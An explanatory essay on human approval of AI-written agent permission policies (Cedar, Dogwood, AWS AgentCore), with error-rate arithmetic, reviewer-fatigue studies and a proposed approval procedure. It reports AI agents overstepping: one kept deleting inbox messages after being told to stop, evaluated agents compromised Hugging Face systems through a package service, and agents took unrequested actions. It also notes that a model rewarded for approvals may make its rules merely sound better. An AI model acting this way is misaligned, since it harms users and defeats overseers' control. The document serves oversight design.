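Suppose the manager who owns the deletion rule can't read Cedar. She writes the rule in English, a model turns it into a policy, a model explains the policy to her, and she clicks "approve". A program then applies the policy to every request the agent makes. If the explanation differs from the policy, the program enforces a rule she didn't agree to.

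### From research proposal to product

The most ambitious version of this arrangement is guaranteed safe AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that AI systems come with a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure. The guarantee rests on a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. They rank ways of obtaining the specification from level 0 (there isn't one) to level 7 (it covers everything people want in every context). At level 5, an AI writes the parts of the specification and people audit all of them, which ranks above handwritten specifications of a few limited properties (level 3). But the ranking reflects how much safety each approach would give "if successfully implemented", so it assumes the audit works.

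The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop these ideas. Its original 2024 plan was to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he cancelled the strand that would have trained specialised models because he expected general models to gain most of those abilities anyway. He is now the programme's technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The new director, Ammann, writes in a revised plan from May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million into tools for modelling and verification, with cybersecurity as the first application.

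Human review matters even more in the new plan. As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". One strand of the programme therefore funds tools that would help people audit specifications by showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The plan gives no results for these tools yet.

Amazon already sells a simpler version for everyday agents. Its AgentCore service puts a gateway between an agent and its tools and checks each call against Cedar policies. Customers can write those policies in English. This feature left its trial period in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AWS's documentation page, *Writing policies in natural language*, describes three steps: write the requirement, convert it, and verify that the generated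 policy matches. The rest of the page is mostly advice on writing the requirement, such as naming who may do what and under which conditions, replacing "reasonable" with an amount, and adding brackets to "A or B and C". It doesn't explain how to verify that the policy matches.

AWS is more explicit about Dogwood, a language it released in 2026 that extends Cedar with rules about earlier events. According to *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, validation "doesn't confirm that the policy says what its author meant". The owner of the source document has to judge whether it does, and the service helps by returning each policy beside the sentence it came from.

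That is safer than showing an explanation alone, if the reviewer can read Dogwood. But the service also produces the sentence, when it first splits the customer's document into separate rules. If it drops "by a supervisor" during the split, the sentence and the policy will still match, and a reviewer can only discover the missing condition by checking the original document.

### Policies that look right beside their English

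A side-by-side comparison can miss a lot, as AWS's own examples show. One rule blocks a bank transfer if the total transferred in the past 12 hours would exceed $50,000. The generated policy adds up every transfer the agent requested, including those that failed or that the policy blocked. AWS points out this choice and calls it the safer reading for a cap.

The policy can also be too strong. If the agent enters $60,000 instead of $600, the policy blocks that request and every other transfer in the session for the next 12 hours, because the blocked request still counts toward the cap and exceeds it on its own. In another way, the policy is too weak. The system checks only events in the current session, so two sessions could move $100,000 between them. Neither the English sentence nor the text of the policy mentions sessions.

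Counting completed transfers instead would create a different problem. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a $5,000 cap and three $2,000 transfers requested at once. A policy that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has completed yet, while a policy that adds up requests blocks the third. The two policies differ by one word, "response" or "request", and "blocks transfers once the total passes $5,000" is a fair paraphrase of both.

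In another of Amazon's examples, a prohibition becomes a permission. The English rule prohibits the agent from starting a transfer unless it has verified the caller's identity for that account within the past 15 minutes. The generated policy permits transfers after such a check and relies on default deny to block the rest. This works until another rule permits transfers. If the bank's document also let the agent make transfers under $100, a second permit rule for that sentence would allow those transfers without an identity check, even though each policy would look right when compared with its own sentence. A forbid rule with verification as its exception would prevent this, because a forbid overrides any permit.

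### How many wrong rules get through

A short calculation shows how errors in the rule, the paraphrase and the review combine. Let p be the share of generated rules that are wrong. Let h be the probability that the paraphrase of a wrong rule hides the fault, and d the probability that a reviewer notices a fault that the paraphrase does show. The share of all rules that are both wrong and approved is:

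p × (h + (1 − h)(1 − d))

If p = 0.15, h = 0.10 and d = 0.60, then 150 of 1,000 rules are wrong. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured all three on the same set of rules. The paraphrase hides the fault in 15 of the wrong rules. The reviewer catches 81 of the other 135 and misses 54. In total, 69 wrong rules get through, or 6.9% of the original 1,000. If the reviewer approves every faithful rule, about 7.5% of the approved rules are wrong, which is half the original error rate. A policy with 20 approved rules would still contain more than one wrong rule on average.

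| Inputs | Wrong and approved (% of all rules) |
|---|---|
| p = 0.15, h = 0.10, d = 0.60 | 6.9 |
| The same, but the reviewer notices every visible fault (d = 1) | 1.5 |
| The same, but the reviewer notices one visible fault in 20 (d = 0.05) | 14.3 |
| The same, but the paraphrase hides half of the faults (h = 0.50) | 10.5 |
| The same, but only 1% of rules are wrong (p = 0.01) | 0.5 |

With these numbers, a better translator helps more than a perfect reviewer. A reviewer who sees few faults will probably grow less careful, but even if d fell to 0.05, a translator that is wrong 1% of the time would leave just under 1% of rules wrong and approved. A perfect reviewer with the original translator would leave 1.5%.

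The formula counts all errors equally, so an error that delays a refund adds as much to the total as one that lets an agent destroy evidence. An organisation would therefore want a separate calculation for its most dangerous permissions.

### One misunderstanding, two errors

It is easy to set h too low. Suppose a test of a model's paraphrases of 1,000 rules finds that 100 are seriously inaccurate. If these are spread evenly across right and wrong rules, 15 of them belong to the 150 wrong rules, which gives h = 0.10. But a model that misinterprets a field when writing a rule may well make the same mistake when explaining it. If 75 of the inaccurate paraphrases belong to wrong rules and hide their faults, the average accuracy of the paraphrases is unchanged, but h is 0.50 and the share of rules that are wrong and approved rises from 6.9% to 10.5%.

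For example, if a manager asks for a rule that requires a supervisor's approval, a model that mistakes the field "approved" for the supervisor's decision would write a rule that checks that field. It would then paraphrase the rule as requiring a supervisor's approval, which matches her request.

A model's paraphrase of a constraint is less reliable when the model has seen the original request. When Amster and colleagues let the describing model read the requirement, claimcheck flagged fewer unfaithful texts. A chat assistant that has just written a policy has already seen the request, so asking it to explain that policy is one of the least reliable ways to get an explanation, even though it is the most convenient.

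Paraphrases can go wrong without any such bias. *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (2026) describes a system in which Gemini summarised access rules in English and Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked each rule against the summary. The summary of a set of only three rules scored 90% because it wrongly merged two that overlapped. Such a mistake could mislead someone approving the rules. Suppose one rule lets the records team delete archived files and another lets the legal team delete files from closed cases. The summary "The records and legal teams may delete archived files from closed cases" sounds stricter than either rule, so a cautious manager would have little reason to object.

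### What reviewers do after fifty prompts

Most of the recent evidence on approval concerns single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, and a perfect reviewer might approve almost as many, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Approving a standing rule is arguably more like approving a plan, so the 97% figure may not apply to rules.

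Anthropic measured attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check, in which a model screens each command, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

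Testers would also have added little to the automatic check. They caught 137 of the 937 commands it blocked (15%) but only 6 of the 116 it missed (5%), so requiring approval from both would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. A reviewer who comes after an automatic check may therefore add much less than her average detection rate suggests.

Anthropic used these results to justify making its automatic check the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Most people would read a company's deletion policy more carefully than a command in somebody else's code. Still, if d fell to 0.05 for rules, review would reduce the share of wrong rules only from 15% to 14.3%.

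People don't necessarily do better when they set the rules themselves. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Sessions took about 11 minutes on average. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or rejected every action. In another, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

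| Group | Unrequested actions blocked (%) | Unrequested actions approved when the participant was asked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 60 | 40 |
| Model referred some actions | 54 | 46 |
| Set rules in advance | 40 | 67 |

The people who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then mostly approved the actions when asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in their group, 133 had a participant's explicit approval. Setting rules may have made people feel protected, but the study didn't test this. Yan also recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the group that approved every action remained reliable. All three groups felt about equally in control.

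Uninformative prompts are another cause of bad approvals. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents causing problems with users' files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effects. For example, approving "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever code the file contains. Standing rules can mislead in the same way. Nearly half of the active command-line users in Anthropic's data had written a rule that automatically allows certain commands, and many of these rules allow anything that starts with "python". Such rules are broader than they look, because a Python program can do almost anything the user can.

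Past approvals are a poor source of new rules. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about agents' permission requests. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and shouldn't count as a stable preference. If a system wrote a rule from fifty approvals from a tired user, and the user confirmed it with one more click, the system would then follow a rule based on fatigue.

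### Choosing a rule because it reads well

The calculation so far assumes that nobody selects which wrong rules the reviewer sees. If someone does, h can rise sharply. Suppose each wrong version of a rule independently has a 10% chance of getting a paraphrase that hides its fault. A person who wants a wrong rule approved can generate 20 versions and submit the one whose paraphrase reads best, without tampering with the model or its output. The chance that at least one version has a misleading paraphrase is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

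Selection can also happen by accident. With the illustrative inputs, a reviewer rejects a wrong rule 54% of the time. Suppose the rule's author assumes that each rejection was about the wording and requests up to two new explanations of the same rule. If the three reviews are independent, the rule is eventually approved with probability 1 − 0.54³, or 84%. The share of rules that are wrong and approved then rises from 6.9% to 12.6%. Keeping earlier rejections with the rule would let the next reviewer see the objections.

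Training on approvals could have a similar effect on a larger scale. If a developer rewards a model whenever people accept its rules, the model can get more reward by writing better rules or by making its rules sound better. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that specifications are subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people or programs optimise for it. The law applies just as well to approval of a specification.

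Names, comments and source documents can also influence an explanation without changing what the rule permits. An organisation should control who can edit these materials as carefully as it controls who can edit the rule, and should give the model that writes the explanation only material that affects enforcement.

### The case for imperfect rules

Even a flawed formal rule can be safer than the usual alternative, an instruction in the agent's prompt, which the agent may ignore. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. If the deletion rule loses the word "supervisor", it still blocks six of the seven kinds of deletion that the manager wanted to forbid.

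*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the general case for rules outside the model. People can trace each decision to an explicit rule, and software can analyse the rule without running the agent. Tightening a rule also keeps every earlier prohibition in place, as long as its terms keep their meaning, whereas adding a sentence to a prompt may change how the model follows the old ones. The paper concedes, however, that existing translators usually produce policies with no guarantee of correctness.

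External rules work only if the agent can't bypass them. The same paper describes an incident in which agents under evaluation at OpenAI had no direct internet connection. They sent requests through a shared service for downloading software packages and went on to compromise systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule about direct connections would not have stopped them, even if it had been translated faithfully.

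A rule may also depend on what the agent reports. In AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, one policy gives a bulk discount to platinum customers who order at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited-edition products. The customer's status comes from a login token that the model can't alter, but the agent supplies the list of products that the policy checks for "limited edition". If the agent leaves that label off, the policy allows the discount, and only a check inside the discount tool could catch the mistake.

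AgentCore's default deny limits the harm from a forgotten permission but not from one that is too broad, so AWS recommends writing restrictions that nobody may override as forbid rules. The identity check would have been a good candidate for a forbid rule.

Reviewers may make the best use of their attention by checking partial constraints. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with narrow guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens or a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. These don't require a definition of "harm". An office could likewise begin with one rule that forbids an AI agent from deleting records under legal hold. The rule would leave most of the agent's behaviour unconstrained, but a lawyer and an engineer could examine it together far more closely than they could examine 80 rules.

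### An approval procedure

The evidence supports a procedure that uses the paraphrase as one check and attaches the approval to something more exact.

The approver should sign the formal policy itself, along with the tool definitions, the meanings of its terms, and the default that applies when no rule matches. If she signs only the paraphrase "blocks transfers once the total passes $5,000", nobody can tell whether she approved the version that counts requested transfers toward the total or the one that counts completed transfers. Someone who can read the notation should sign too, since reviewers who read formal program specifications directly caught most of the known errors in one of the studies described earlier.

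**Reviewers should compare a blind paraphrase with the original document.** The model that writes the paraphrase shouldn't be given the request, the earlier conversation or the sentences into which another model split the document. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) uses blind back-translation for mathematics, and a judge decides whether the description of the Lean version implies the textbook's statement and whether the reverse holds. Its scoring accepts a version stronger than the original, which makes sense for a theorem. Under the same scoring, a policy that forbids all deletions would pass because it implies the deletion rule, so for a constraint the implication has to hold in both directions.

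**Decide concrete cases before approving.** People chose correct policies more often when PICK asked them about individual requests than when they read the candidates. The cases should cover choices that the English leaves open. AWS lists several of these in its advice to authors, and each can become a question for the approver:

| What the English leaves open | Question for the approver |
|---|---|
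| Attempts or completed actions | The policy blocked a mistaken request for $60,000. May the agent transfer $100 an hour later? |
| When the period starts | The agent reached its daily limit at 11 p.m. May it make another transfer at 1 a.m.? |
| What the limit applies to | The agent has made the maximum number of refunds on one account. May it refund a different account? |
| The exact boundary | The agent has made two refunds this hour. May it make a third? |

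For rules about earlier events, someone may have to write these cases by hand. InfoQ reports that Cedar's automated analysis doesn't work on Dogwood's conditions about past events. Software can analyse the deletion rule if it is written in Cedar, but the rule then has to rely on a field called "approved". Writing it in Dogwood would let it check for the approval itself, but without that analysis.

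**Comparing each new version with the last one helps reviewers catch changes that are easy to misjudge.** In an example from AWS, a policy allows a discount on orders of at least 50 items unless they include limited-edition products. An edit changes the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The policy now allows a discount on 73 limited-edition items, which it previously refused, even though the longer condition looks stricter. Cedar's analysis tool reports the new version as more permissive. Participants in the PolicySummarizer study also judged policy changes much better with computed summaries than with the raw text.

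Saved tests are a weaker substitute for this comparison. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* describes a service that proposes changes to a policy and shows the reviewer how each change affects the saved tests. AWS calls this effect the most important indicator on the screen. In its example, one of four tests fails because the policy grants parental leave to a part-time employee with eight months' service. The right correction excludes part-time employees, but excluding everyone with less than nine months' service would also make that test pass. Unless another test covers a full-time employee with eight months' service, the reviewer will see four passes with either change.

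People can keep the number of reviews manageable by approving a few permanent requirements and having a solver check every later change against them. In *ActGov* (2026), a model drafts and revises an agent's policies, but the system deploys an update only after a solver finds no case that breaks the requirements. If "no agent may delete a record under legal hold" is one of them, no later revision can silently remove that protection. Reviewers can then spend their time on the permanent requirements and on changes that grant new access.

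**A policy needs new approval when the tools or vocabulary change.** Its meaning can change while its text stays the same. Suppose a policy allows refunds of up to 2,500 and the refund tool measures amounts in cents, so the limit is $25. If an update makes the tool use dollars, the limit becomes $2,500. Adding a new tool can also create problems, especially if a model decides which rules cover it. Yan tested a model that sorts tools into action categories such as "delete" and "spend" from their descriptions. When asked repeatedly, it labeled five of ten difficult tools inconsistently. In a simulation, "never" rules based on its labels failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked.
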